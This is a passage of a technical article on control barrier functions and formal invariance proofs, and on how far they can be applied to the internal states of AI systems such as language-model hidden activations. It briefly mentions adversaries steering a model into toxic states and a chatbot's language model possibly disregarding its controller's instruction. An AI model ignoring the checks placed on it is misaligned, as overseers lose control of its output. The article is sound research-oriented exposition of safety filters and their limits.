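# Formal safety guarantees on the internal state of AI systems and their limits

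## What a guarantee on internal state claims

A formal guarantee on internal state is a mathematical proof that certain variables inside a system never leave a region its designer has declared acceptable. Such proofs come from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines by feedback, and engineers have used them for cruise control, walking robots and quadrotors. Researchers now apply the same methods to variables inside AI systems, such as the vectors a language model computes before producing its next word, the compressed description of a scene that a robot's software extracts from camera images, or a number that a programmer has labelled "arousal" and used to adjust a chatbot's tone.

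People usually want such a proof to assure them that the system will do no harm. The proof itself concerns the variables, and it takes several further claims to get from there to a conclusion about harm.

### A tank of hot water

An electric water tank stands in a room at 20 °C, and its water must never get hotter than 60 °C. The tank's *state* is whatever carries over from one moment to the next and affects what happens then. For a simple tank, a single number is enough to describe the state: the water temperature T. A designer could instead choose the temperatures at the top and bottom of the tank, or the temperature and the pressure. The quantities the designer chooses are the *state variables*.

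The *dynamics* are the rule by which the state changes over time. Suppose the water loses heat at a rate of one tenth of its excess over room temperature per hour, and the heating element at full power adds 8 degrees an hour. Then

dT/dt = −0.1 (T − 20) + 8u

where u, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of full power in use. This u is the *control input*, the correction that a controller applies to the state. Temperatures up to 60 °C form the *admissible region*, the set of states that the designer declares acceptable.

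Declaring a region admissible does not keep the water inside it. On constant full power, this tank would heat up toward 100 °C and pass 60 °C on the way. A set is *invariant* if the state never leaves it once inside, and whether the admissible region is invariant depends on the controller. At 60 °C the tank loses 4 degrees an hour, which is exactly what half power puts back. So any controller that keeps the power at half or less whenever the water is at 60 °C makes the region invariant, whatever it does at lower temperatures. If somebody turns the dial to full just as the water reaches the limit, a component between the dial and the heating element can reduce the request to half. Engineers call such a component a *safety filter*. It changes a proposed input only as much as the safety condition requires.

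For some regions, no controller can keep the state inside from every starting point. If the heating element stayed hot after the power went off, a tank at 59.9 °C might overshoot the limit whatever the controller did. Mathematicians therefore single out the *viability kernel*, the largest part of the region from which some control input can keep the state inside the region forever.

The word "safe" has a narrow meaning in this field. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), a widely used introduction, defines a system as safe with respect to a set when every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it. Harm is not part of the definition and is considered only when someone chooses the set. For example, water at 60 °C can scald a hand within seconds, but a tank that delivers it is still safe with respect to the set T ≤ 60 °C.

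An *action* is what a system does in the world. For the tank's heater, the action and the control input are nearly the same, since both amount to heat going into water, and engineers often use the terms interchangeably. *CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024), for instance, counts pressure on a car's accelerator pedal as an action. In an AI system the two differ, because the control input may be a small vector that a controller adds to a hidden layer of the network, while the action is the sentence the network outputs or the payment an agent makes.

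### Four kinds of internal state

In classical engineering, the state describes a machine. A vehicle's state consists of its position, speed and heading. Sensors measure these, and the laws of physics describe how they change. This is *world state*, the condition of a system's surroundings and of any body it controls, and people ordinarily define harm in terms of it. A guarantee may cover only world state even when an AI system helps control the machine. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys designs in which a language model resets goals and limits every few seconds or minutes while a fast conventional controller keeps the machine stable. Any proof for these designs is about the machine. It treats the language model as a source of delays and errors and does not include the model's hidden vectors.

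Sometimes nobody can write down the physical quantities that a safety condition depends on. For example, a robot that must not spill a container may see only images, and "about to spill" has no convenient formula in pixels or joint angles. Designers then train an *encoder*, a map that compresses observations or world states into a short list of numbers, and state the safety condition on its output, the *latent state*. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) describes a physical system with state x, an encoder that turns it into z = E(x), and a controller that uses only z. Compression loses information, so many different physical states can have the same z.

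Language models also have hidden state. A model turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) treats the contents of one layer as the state and depth as time, so each layer is one step of the dynamics. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada, 2025) takes the same approach, with a state made up of the vectors for all the tokens. Its safe region is the set of states for which a classifier rates the resulting sentence below a chosen toxicity threshold. A trajectory here lasts for a single pass through the network and ends with one new token. The next pass starts from the text with that token added.

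*BarrierSteer* (2026) instead tracks the hidden state from one generated token to the next and uses a learned classifier to mark out the safe part of the hidden-state space. Miyaoka and Inoue take the generated text, rather than the hidden vectors, as the state. The claim that a language model's state "stays in the safe set" can therefore refer to one pass through the layers, to the hidden vectors over a whole reply, or to the generated text. A proof for one of these does not automatically apply to another.

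A programmer can also simply invent the state. Sharma (2026), in *Gubernaut*, wraps a language model in a small deterministic program that maintains three numbers: equilibrium, arousal and perseveration. A separate model rates each incoming message for intensity I, from 0 to 1, and for valence v, from −1 (hostile) to +1. Arousal then changes by the rule

arousal ← clip(arousal + g·P − d), with P = I · max(0, −v)

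where g and d are fixed constants and "clip" cuts off values outside the permitted range. Hostile messages push arousal up, heated but friendly ones contribute nothing, and in the absence of hostility the number sinks back by d each turn. The program uses its three numbers to select one of a few fixed instructions, together with a limit on how randomly the model may choose its words, and passes both to the language model that writes the reply.

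Designs of this type have precedents. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) describes agents with internal variables that each have a preferred value, called a set point. The agent has access to the gap between each variable and its set point. The paper treats these variables as separate from the external environment, though one action can change both. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) gives simulated people scores from 0 to 10 for stress, self-control depletion and cognitive load. A language model assigns the scores, and the paper presents them as rough estimates rather than measurements from a psychological questionnaire. It is easy to read too much into the psychological names. A proof that a variable called "stress" stays below 7 doesn't establish whether that variable has anything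 to do with how the agent behaves.

### From a bounded state to a safe action

Someone who argues that a system is safe because its internal state stays in a region is relying on four claims at once:

1. *Invariance*: in the mathematical model, the state stays in the region.
2. *Fidelity*: the running system behaves as the model does, or closely enough.
3. *Coverage*: the state variables capture what safety depends on.
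4. *Consequence*: as long as the state is in the region, the system's actions are safe.

Given a set and a rule of motion, the classical theorem determines whether the set is invariant, meaning that the rule never carries the state out of it. The theorem does not cover where the rule came from, what the variables leave out, or what happens downstream of them. The tank can fail at each of these points while the theorem still holds. The relay that switches the element may weld shut, so that the real power no longer follows u. Pressure may build up behind a blocked valve while the temperature looks normal. Even if everything works, the hot water may scald a child's hand under the tap.

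Engineers have long worried about how closely a model matches the real system. Ames and colleagues note that noise and modelling errors can push a real system out of a set that its model never leaves, and their method has the advantage of also drawing the state back in. The gap between model and running system is larger for language models. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, describe the transformer, the network design behind most language models, by a smooth differential equation. The equation omits the separate layers and finite precision of real networks, and the fact that they pick tokens partly at random. Singh, Singh and colleagues therefore limit their guarantees to the equation and the toxicity score, and state explicitly that these guarantees do not cover a deployed language model. Du and Chan are similarly careful about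 language models that supervise machines. They outline how a stability guarantee would follow if the language model's errors had a known bound, but they call the outline a design template, "not a theorem".

Coverage can fail even when fidelity is perfect. Mootz and colleagues construct a system whose latent model predicts the latent state without error while the physical state, which the encoder does not see, becomes arbitrarily unsafe. A filter that reads only the latent state classifies the system as safe throughout. Extending a guarantee from the latent state to the world state is known as *transfer* and requires a separate proof.

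Sharma acknowledges that the design is weakest on consequence. Given the same sequence of ratings, the controller passes through exactly the same states on any computer, and it has no text channel, so a hostile message cannot instruct it to change state. But the language model that writes the reply does read the message, and it may not follow the controller's instruction. Sharma treats compliance as an empirical question and describes it as supported rather than proven. Even a compliant model could be unsafe, since a chatbot can give dangerous advice in a calm tone.

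How hard each claim is to establish depends on the kind of state. With a controlled machine, harm depends mostly on the machine's own position, speed or temperature. If the designer has chosen the variables and the region sensibly, coverage and consequence need little further argument, and most of the difficulty is in making the model match the machine. The methods earned their reputation on systems of this kind.

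Invariance is easy to prove for a designed variable such as arousal, because the controller's code is itself the model and a single clipping instruction already keeps arousal within its range. The proof is of little use until someone connects arousal to behaviour. For latent states in robots, the main difficulty is usually coverage, in addition to any error in the learned dynamics. Hidden activations of language models are the hardest case, because the equations are idealised, a classifier's score stands in for harm, and the vector must still become text, and perhaps a tool call, before it affects anything in the world.

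### Where the ideas come from

The central theorem comes from a paper in German on where the solutions of differential equations can lie, which Mitio Nagumo of the Imperial University of Osaka presented in May 1942. Menner and Lavretsky's *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (2024) is an English version. For well-behaved systems, the theorem is that a set is invariant exactly when the dynamics nowhere point outward at its edge. The half-power rule for the tank is an instance. Nagumo calls a set "admissible" if from each of its points at least one solution stays inside for a while, which is a fact about the dynamics. In the control setting, the term instead refers to a region the designer has declared admissible, and its invariance still needs a proof.

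Mathematicians rediscovered the theorem more than once, including Bony and Brezis around 1970, according to Ames and colleagues. It applied to systems without control inputs. Viability theory, which the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed from the 1970s on, extended the work to systems with control inputs, where the question is whether some choice of inputs keeps the state within its constraints. *Barrier States Theory for Safety-Critical Multi-Objective Control* (Almubarak, Sadegh and Theodorou, 2023) gives "viable" as a synonym for "controlled invariant", which describes a set that a suitable controller can make invariant.

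Control theory took the notion of safety from computer science. Leslie Lamport introduced it in 1977, for proving programs correct, as the requirement that bad things do not happen. In the 2000s Stephen Prajna, partly with Ali Jadbabaie, developed the *barrier certificate*, a function of the state whose behaviour as the system evolves proves that the system never reaches an unsafe set. It was useful in practice because it avoided computing all the states the system could reach. Peter Wieland and Frank Allgöwer added a control input in 2007 and coined the name *control barrier function* (CBF). Such a function is non-negative inside a region, and a controller can use it to find which inputs keep the state there. In the 2010s Aaron Ames, Jessy Grizzle, Paulo Tabuada and others gave it the form now in general use, which lets the state approach the edge of the region as long as it slows down as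 it gets closer.

Language models entered this research in 2023, when *Taming AI Bots* (2023) analysed whether an adversary could steer a model into a toxic state and mentioned barrier methods as one way to prevent it. The following year, Miyaoka and Inoue built a CBF filter for generated text, treating the text as a vehicle's path and undesirable text as an obstacle to avoid. In 2025 Silvestre, Tabuada and colleagues applied the barrier to the vectors inside the transformer instead of the text. *BarrierSteer* and the work of Singh and colleagues followed in 2026. In October of that year, a survey by Rodríguez Abella and colleagues of the links between control theory and deep learning still described barrier functions for language models as a recent and exploratory direction.

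## How a barrier function keeps a state inside a region

The half-power rule for the water tank takes effect only at 60 °C, which leaves no margin for a late measurement. A control barrier function replaces that rule with one that tightens gradually as the state approaches the edge of the region.

A system even simpler than the tank is enough to show how this works:

dx/dt = 2 + u

The state x drifts upward by 2 units per unit of time, and the control input u, which can be any real number, adds to the drift. The admissible region is x ≤ 10. Another component, perhaps a person or a neural network, proposes a *nominal input*, which here is usually 0. With a nominal input of 0 and no correction, a state that starts at 0 passes 10 after 5 units of time.

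### Nagumo's condition at the edge

The theory describes a region by a function h that is positive inside, zero at the edge and negative outside. For x ≤ 10, the natural choice is h = 10 − x. As the state moves, h changes at the rate

dh/dt = ∇h(x) · dx/dt

where ∇h, the gradient, lists how fast h changes with each state variable. In the example the gradient is −1, so dh/dt = −(2 + u).

By Nagumo's theorem, the region is invariant exactly when dh/dt ≥ 0 at every point where h = 0. In the example, this requires u ≤ −2 at x = 10 and doesn't restrict u anywhere else.

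Nagumo stated his condition in terms of the set itself, without a function h. In Menner and Lavretsky's translation, the condition is that from each point of the set, there are arbitrarily short times after which the dynamics lead almost exactly to a point of the set. This ensures that at least one solution of the equation stays in the set for a while. To ensure that every solution stays, Nagumo added an assumption, such as strictly inward motion at the edge or a *Lipschitz* condition, which limits how sharply the dynamics can differ between neighbouring points.

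The equation dx/dt = −√|x| shows why the Lipschitz condition is needed. If the region is x ≥ 0, the rate of change at the boundary x = 0 is zero, so it does not point outward, and a state that starts there can stay there forever. But x = −t²/4 also solves the equation for t ≥ 0, and this solution starts at 0 and leaves the region immediately. The second solution is possible because √|x| is infinitely steep at zero, which violates the Lipschitz condition.

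A badly chosen h can also satisfy the condition when the state leaves the region. *Characterizing Safety*, by Konda, Ames and Coogan, gives the example of the system dx/dt = −1, whose state moves out of the region x ≥ 0. With h = x³, the gradient 3x² is zero at the edge, so dh/dt is also zero and the condition holds there. With h = x, the same region correctly fails the test. The usual form of the theorem therefore requires the gradient of h to be nonzero everywhere on the edge.

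### Barrier certificates

Nagumo's theorem tests a region that somebody has already proposed. Often an engineer knows only where a system may start and which states would be disastrous, and wants to know whether it can get from one to the other. Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, settle this with a function B that has three properties:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every possible starting state.
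- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
- B never increases as the system evolves, whatever disturbance from a stated range acts on it.

The proof is short. B starts at or below zero and cannot rise, so the system cannot reach a state where B is positive.

A certificate applies to a system whose controller is already fixed. Suppose the controller in the example is u = −x/5, so that dx/dt = 2 − x/5. From any start below 10, the state climbs towards 10 and never passes it. The obvious candidate, B = x − 10, still fails because B rises whenever x rises, so a failed candidate does not show that the system is unsafe. A function that works is B = 0 for x ≤ 10 and B = (x − 10)² for x > 10. It is constant over all the starting states. Beyond 10, the dynamics push the state back down, so B falls over time.

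Prajna and Jadbabaie also give a less restrictive version, in which B must not increase at points where B = 0 but may increase elsewhere. As printed, this version fails on the cubic example above, with B = −x³. Requiring B to strictly decrease at those points corrects it.

Certificates are easier to search for in the stricter version, which requires the inequality at every state. Any weighted average of two such certificates is also a certificate, so they form a convex set, which standard optimisation software can search efficiently. For systems with polynomial dynamics, Prajna and Jadbabaie look for a polynomial B and require certain expressions to be sums of squares, which can never be negative. If the degree of the polynomials is fixed, the computation needed for the search grows only polynomially with the number of state variables. For systems that switch between modes, as a thermostat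 does, they use one function per mode and check that no switch can take the value from non-positive to positive.

### The condition on the control input

A certificate can verify a finished controller, but a designer also needs a way to choose the input. Wieland and Allgöwer's 2007 control barrier function required, at each state, an input that makes dh/dt ≥ 0. In the example, this means u ≤ −2 everywhere, so a state at 3 could never rise to 4, even though the limit is 10.

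Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, replaced this with a weaker condition:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an *extended class K function*, meaning it is continuous, strictly increasing and zero at zero. The simplest choice is α(h) = h. The condition allows h to fall quickly when it is large, but only slowly when it is small. At the edge of the region, α(h) is zero, so the condition is the same as Nagumo's.

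For a system of the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where f is the motion without control and g describes how the input enters, a function h is a control barrier function if at every state some available input satisfies

∇h · f(x) + (∇h · g(x)) u ≥ −α(h(x))

*Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026), on building controllers from reusable parts, uses essentially the same definition ten years later.

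With α(h) = h, the condition in the example is −(2 + u) ≥ −(10 − x), or

u ≤ 8 − x

| State x | h = 10 − x | Largest permitted u | Fastest permitted dx/dt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 9 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 12 | −2 | −4 | −2 |

A nominal input of 0 is therefore acceptable until x = 8. Beyond that the input must be negative, and at x = 10 it must be at most −2, the value that cancels the drift.

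The function α determines how early the controller intervenes. For the region x ≤ 10, the controller leaves a nominal input of 0 unchanged until x = 9.6 if α(h) = 5h, but only until x = 6 if α(h) = h/2. A steeper α delays the correction but makes it more abrupt.

### Why the state stays inside

The argument compares h with a quantity that is known to stay non-negative. Suppose that dh/dt ≥ −h at all times. Then

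d/dt (eᵗ h) = eᵗ (dh/dt + h) ≥ 0

so eᵗh never decreases. It starts at h(0), which gives

h(t) ≥ e⁻ᵗ h(0)

If the state starts inside the region, h(0) is at least zero. The right-hand side can shrink towards zero but never becomes negative, so h never becomes negative either.

For other choices of α, we compare h with the solution w of dw/dt = −α(w) that starts at the same value. Since dh/dt ≥ −α(h), h stays at or above w. The solution w cannot become negative, because it rises at any negative value.

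In the example, a state that starts at 0 with a nominal input of 0 rises steadily and reaches 8 at time 4. From then on the controller applies u = 8 − x, so dx/dt = 10 − x and

x(t) = 10 − 2e^−(t−4)

The state is 9.26 at time 5 and 9.96 at time 8. It gets arbitrarily close to 10 but never reaches it.

The inequality also applies outside the region, which is why the state tends to return if something knocks it out. At x = 12, for example, h = −2, and the bound h(t) ≥ −2e⁻ᵗ means the excess over 10 shrinks by at least 63 percent per unit of time.

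A region can be invariant even if states outside it do not move back toward it. Konda and colleagues give the example dx/dt = x with the region x ≥ 0. A state that starts in the region stays there, but one that starts slightly below zero moves away from it. No extended class K function can satisfy the condition outside this region, so Konda and colleagues allow a wider class of comparison functions that covers such cases.

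Inside the region, the condition usually excludes very little. Ames and colleagues prove that if an invariant region is closed and bounded, and the h that describes it has a non-zero gradient along the edge, then h satisfies the condition throughout the region for some α. This can fail when the region is unbounded. They construct an example where the dynamics point strictly inward everywhere on the edge, but no α works because h can fall arbitrarily fast just inside the edge at points far enough out. The region x ≤ 10 is also unbounded, but it avoids this problem because the drift is the same everywhere.

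### The safety filter

The condition usually leaves many permitted inputs. A safety filter selects the one closest to the nominal input k by solving

minimise ‖u − k‖² subject to ∇h · f(x) + (∇h · g(x)) u ≥ −α(h(x))

This is a *quadratic program* (QP), which minimises a quadratic expression under linear constraints. The constraint here is linear because the state is known when the program is solved, so u is the only unknown. Computers can solve small QPs very quickly. Ames and colleagues mention controllers built on similar programs that ran 200 to 1,000 times a second on a walking robot and on scale-model cars.

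With a single constraint and no limits on u, the program has an explicit solution. Write

a = ∇h · g(x) and b = −α(h(x)) − ∇h · f(x)

so that the constraint becomes a · u ≥ b. The permitted inputs fill everything on one side of a flat boundary. If k is on the permitted side, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise the closest permitted input is the point of the boundary directly opposite k, which one reaches by moving from k in the direction of a. So u = k + λa for some number λ. Substituting this into a · u = b gives λ = (b − a · k)/‖a‖². A single formula covers both cases:

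u* = k + max(0, b − a · k) a/‖a‖²

In the example a = −1 and b = x − 8, and the formula reduces to

u* = min(k, 8 − x)

At x = 9, the filter replaces a nominal input of 0 with −1. A nominal input of −5 already drives the state downward, and the filter leaves it unchanged throughout the region.

When there are several constraints, the solution depends on which of them are active. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) divides the state space into pieces, each with its own formula, so that the computer only has to detect when the state moves from one piece to another. If the input also has limits, the constraints may conflict and leave no permitted input. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem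 for linear systems.

The filter makes the smallest correction that maintains safety, but even that correction can prevent the nominal controller from achieving its goal. MathWorks' *Enforce Safety Constraints with Control Barrier Functions*, the documentation for a commercial implementation, warns that the combined system may lose the nominal controller's stability margins and tells users to recheck it. One remedy is to add the goal to the quadratic program as a constraint that can be relaxed when it conflicts with safety.

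Ames and colleagues use a barrier function to keep a simulated car with adaptive cruise control at a safe distance from the car in front. The car should drive at 22 metres per second, but its distance to the car in front, in metres, must be at least 1.8 times its speed in metres per second. It starts at 18 metres per second, 150 metres behind a car travelling at 10 metres per second. It reaches the desired speed while the gap is large enough, later slows to match the car in front, and keeps the required distance throughout. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a fighter jet that flew with control barrier functions.

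### The theorem and its hypotheses

The standard invariance theorem, as Ames and colleagues set it out in their 2019 introduction, depends on all of the following:

1. *Dynamics*: the state follows dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, with f and g locally Lipschitz.
2. *Region*: the region is the set where h(x) ≥ 0, and h is continuously differentiable.
3. *Edge*: the gradient of h is not zero at any point where h(x) = 0.
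4. *Available inputs*: for some extended class K function α, at every state in a domain D that contains the region, at least one available input satisfies dh/dt ≥ −α(h).
5. *Compliance*: the controller applies an input that satisfies this inequality at every state in D.
6. *Regularity*: the input is a Lipschitz continuous function of the state.
7. *Start*: the state begins inside the region.

Under these hypotheses, h(x(t)) ≥ 0 for as long as the solution exists.

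The theorem applies only while a solution exists. In some differential equations, the state goes to infinity in finite time, and the solution does not continue past that point. This cannot happen if the region is closed and bounded.

Hypotheses 1 and 5 are stronger than they look because the controller needs the true f and g and the true current state to check the inequality. Under disturbances, the guarantee can weaken to the invariance of a somewhat larger set, and *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions for this.

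A controller that switches abruptly between inputs may satisfy the inequality at every state and still violate Hypothesis 6. The theorem then does not apply, because the equation may have no solution in the ordinary sense. The filter in the example, min(0, 8 − x), has a corner at x = 8 but no jump, so it satisfies the hypothesis. In their 2016 paper, Ames and colleagues prove the Lipschitz property for a quadratic program with one safety constraint and one flexible goal, provided that the input always affects the barrier function. They do not prove it for programs that also limit the input.

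Konda and colleagues show that hypothesis 3 is unnecessary if the inequality also holds outside the region. Without that hypothesis, satisfying the inequality only inside the region does not guarantee that the state stays there. For dx/dt = −1 and h = x³, some extended class K function satisfies the inequality at every state in the region x ≥ 0, but the state still leaves because the inequality fails immediately outside.

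### When the input acts with a delay

In the example, the controller sets the speed of the state directly. Often it can only set the acceleration. Let v be the speed, so that

dx/dt = v and dv/dt = u

With h = 10 − x, dh/dt is −v, which doesn't contain u, so no input can change whether the inequality holds at a given moment. In the filter's formula, a is zero, so the correction would require division by zero. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) points out that even unlimited actuation doesn't help here.

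The *relative degree* of h is the number of times one has to differentiate it before the input appears. It was 1 in the original example and is 2 now, since the second derivative of h is −u. The usual solution is to define a second function that includes the speed:

h₁ = dh/dt + h = 10 − x − v

As long as h₁ ≥ 0, the original inequality dh/dt ≥ −h holds, and the comparison argument keeps x at or below 10. The input does appear in the derivative of h₁, so an ordinary filter can keep h₁ non-negative. Its condition, dh₁/dt ≥ −h₁, becomes

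u ≤ 10 − x − 2v

At x = 5 and v = 2, the controller may still accelerate by up to 1, but at x = 8 and the same speed, it must brake by at least 2.

The guarantee now covers fewer starting states, since both h and h₁ must be non-negative at the start. A state with x = 9 and v = 5 is inside the region x ≤ 10, but h₁ is −4. If the designer uses h₁ = dh/dt + 5h instead, h₁ is zero and the guarantee covers this state. The filter then requires an immediate deceleration of 25, which a real machine may not be able to deliver. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) describes the same difficulty for mobile robots, which can be some distance from an obstacle but already moving too fast to avoid it.

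For higher relative degrees, one repeats the construction. Ames and colleagues call the resulting functions *exponential control barrier functions* and use them for a robot that walks across stepping stones. To land on the next stone, the moving foot must stay inside one circle and outside another. These constraints are on position, while the motors produce forces, so the relative degree is 2.

### When the state moves in steps

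Software updates its variables in steps, and language models compute layer by layer and write token by token. A state that moves in steps can jump over the edge without ever being on it, so a condition at the edge is no longer enough. The discrete-time condition instead compares the value of h before and after each step:

h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − γ) h(xₖ), with 0 < γ ≤ 1

The margin h can shrink by at most a fraction γ in each step. After k steps, h is at least (1 − γ)ᵏ times its starting value, so it never becomes negative if the state starts inside the region. The inequality goes back to Agrawal and Sreenath's 2017 work on walking robots, which *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) cites.

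With γ = 1, the condition requires only that the next state lie in the region. Sharma's controller enforces this condition on arousal by clipping it to its range. A smaller γ makes the state approach the edge more gradually.

A filter designed for continuous time can fail when a computer applies it in steps. Suppose the controller in the example holds each input for a time τ, so that

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + τ(2 + uₖ)

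At x = 8, the continuous-time filter lets an input of 0 through. With τ = 0.5 the next state is 9, which is fine. With τ = 1.5 it is 11, outside the region, although the controller followed the rule exactly. For this system the continuous-time rule remains safe for steps of up to 1. For longer steps, one has to impose the discrete condition itself, which works out as

u ≤ γ(10 − x)/τ − 2

With τ = 1.5 and γ = 1, the largest permitted input at x = 8 is about −0.67, and the next state is exactly 10.

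The discrete version can also be much harder to compute because it involves h at the next state. If h is curved, the constraint is no longer linear in u, so finding the closest permitted input is no longer a quadratic program.

### When the motion is partly random

Random disturbances can make it impossible to guarantee with certainty that the state stays in the region. Suppose the example uses steps of length 1, and each step adds a normally distributed error with mean 0 and variance 2. From any state between 8 and 10, the filter aims the next state at exactly 10. The error is positive half the time, so the state leaves the region with probability one half at every such step.

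What one can still prove is an upper bound on the probability of leaving. Prajna and co-authors extended barrier certificates in this direction in *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*. In its simplest form, the method needs a function B that is never negative, is at least 1 at every unsafe state, and does not increase on average from one step to the next. Then

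probability of ever reaching an unsafe state ≤ B(x₀)

where x₀ is the starting state. To see why, imagine stopping the process as soon as it reaches an unsafe state. The average of B over all possible runs cannot have risen above B(x₀). But every run that stopped at an unsafe state contributes at least 1 to this average, so the share of such runs is at most B(x₀).

Suppose the controller in the noisy example always applies u = −3, so that the state falls by 1 per step on average. The function B = e^(x − 10) then has the required properties. It equals 1 at the edge and is larger beyond it, and its average stays constant for this drift and variance. From x = 5, the probability of ever passing 10 is at most e⁻⁵, about 0.7 percent. From x = 9, the bound is 37 percent. The guarantee is much stronger for states that start far from the edge, whereas the deterministic theorem gives the same guarantee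 for every starting state in the region.

A suitable function whose average never rises often does not exist. If the average can rise by at most c per step, the probability of leaving the region within N steps is at most B(x₀) + cN. With B(x₀) = 0.01 and c = 0.0001, this bound is 2 percent over 100 steps. Over 10,000 steps it is 1.01, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

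## Proving the bound for systems with learned parts

The invariance theorem assumes that at every state in the region, some available input keeps h from falling too fast. For dx/dt = 2 + u with an unlimited input, one line of algebra is enough to show this. Proving it becomes the hardest part of the work when inputs have limits, or when a neural network is the controller, the model of the dynamics, or the barrier function.

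Input limits make a barrier function harder to find, even without a network. Suppose the input again sets the acceleration of x, and the strongest braking is u = −5. From speed v, stopping takes a distance of v²/10. At x = 9 and v = 5 that distance is 2.5, so x passes 10 whatever the controller does. The viability kernel contains only states with x ≤ 10 and, for those moving towards the limit, x + v²/10 ≤ 10. A barrier function has to describe this set or a smaller invariant part of it. Nobody has such a formula for a quadrotor, so a computer must search for the function and then check it.

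### Samples and proofs

The check that needs the least computation is to draw many states at random and test the inequality at each. If the inequality fails on one hundred-thousandth of the region, 10,000 random samples will miss the failure about 90 percent of the time. The running system may still reach the failing states, because it doesn't visit states at random, and a controller whose task lies near the limit spends much of its time there.

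Checking samples proves the inequality only if something is known about the states between them. If the margin in the inequality changes by at most L per unit of distance, and every state lies within a distance r of some sample, then a margin of at least Lr at every sample proves the inequality everywhere. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 samples, six need 10¹² and ten need 10²⁰.

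Test runs have the same weakness. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) compared several ways of training controllers by trial and error. One method, which applied a heavy penalty for leaving the safe region, produced controllers that stayed safe in all 10,000 test runs of a simulated vehicle. The paper's own method, which comes with a proof, had the same score. On a simulated quadrotor, controllers trained with the penalty method failed in about 1 run in 1,000.

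### Sum-of-squares programming

Sum-of-squares programming covers all states at once by means of an algebraic identity. Take dx/dt = x − x³ and the region from −2 to 2, with h = 4 − x². The condition dh/dt ≥ −h works out as 2x⁴ − 3x² + 4 ≥ 0, and

2x⁴ − 3x² + 4 = 2(x² − 3/4)² + 23/8

The right-hand side is never negative, so the condition holds at every x. Software finds such identities by searching over a matrix of coefficients. For polynomials of degree 8, the matrix has 35 rows with three state variables and 1,001 rows with ten.

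The search gets harder when the controller is also unknown. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (Chun, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a small set that a known controller keeps invariant. It then searches for a larger safe set and a polynomial controller that brings every state in it to the small set within a fixed time and within the input limits. The conditions multiply the unknown controller by the gradient of an unknown function, so the problem is no longer convex. The algorithm fixes one unknown while improving the other, and in general reaches only a local optimum. The certified set can therefore be smaller than necessary, but the certificate is still valid.

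Neural networks are not polynomials, which is a more serious restriction for learned systems. Chun and colleagues allow a polynomial approximation of the dynamics, but the certificate then applies to the approximation, and a separate margin must cover the approximation error. System size is also a problem in practice. For one of their comparison methods, Yun and colleagues used a sum-of-squares barrier on the vehicle, which has three state variables, but switched to a barrier built by repeated differentiation for the quadrotor, which has ten.

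### Training a network and then verifying it

A neural network can represent barriers of almost any shape. The designer trains it to satisfy the barrier inequality at sampled states, often adding to the training set the states where the inequality fails. The trained network is only a candidate barrier until one proves that its value is negative at every unsafe state and that the inequality holds wherever its value is non-negative.

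Many earlier verifiers passed the exact formula to a general-purpose logic solver, which becomes very slow as the network grows. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, work with bounds instead. They divide the state space into cells, and within each cell they enclose the network, its gradient and the dynamics between linear functions. The inequality also contains products, such as gradient times dynamics. If a ≥ a₀ and b ≥ b₀ throughout the cell, then (a − a₀)(b − b₀) ≥ 0, so

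ab ≥ a₀b + ab₀ − a₀b₀

and the right-hand side contains no product of two varying quantities. If the resulting lower bound on the margin is non-negative across the cell, the inequality holds at every state in it. Otherwise the program splits the cell and tries again, since the bounds are tighter on smaller cells. A cell that never passes may contain a real violation, or the bounds may just be too loose. Vertovec and colleagues verified larger networks this way than the logic solvers could handle.

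Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, considered how a safety regulator might find an invariant set for a vendor's finished neural controller without changing the controller. Existing verification software can prove that a function maps every point of one box into another box. If one time step of the controlled system maps a box into itself, every later step does too, so the box is invariant. But the invariant sets of a strongly nonlinear system are rarely box-shaped.

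Song and colleagues therefore train a second network to change the coordinates so that a fixed box becomes invariant. This network is invertible and keeps the number of variables the same, so it loses no information and the proof also applies to the original state variables.

In each training round for the pendulum, the program samples 4,096 states from inside the box, 4,096 from its boundary, 2,048 from a search for the worst cases, and up to 2,048 that caused problems in earlier rounds. It follows each state for three steps and adjusts the network to reduce any departures from the box. Good behaviour on these samples makes the box a plausible candidate. The proof comes afterwards, when the verification software bounds the next state for every state in the box.

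Song and colleagues obtained a proof for all 45 controllers they tried:

| System | State variables | Controllers | Proofs | Volume of the set, as a share of the volume experts preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 20 | 20 | 52–73% |
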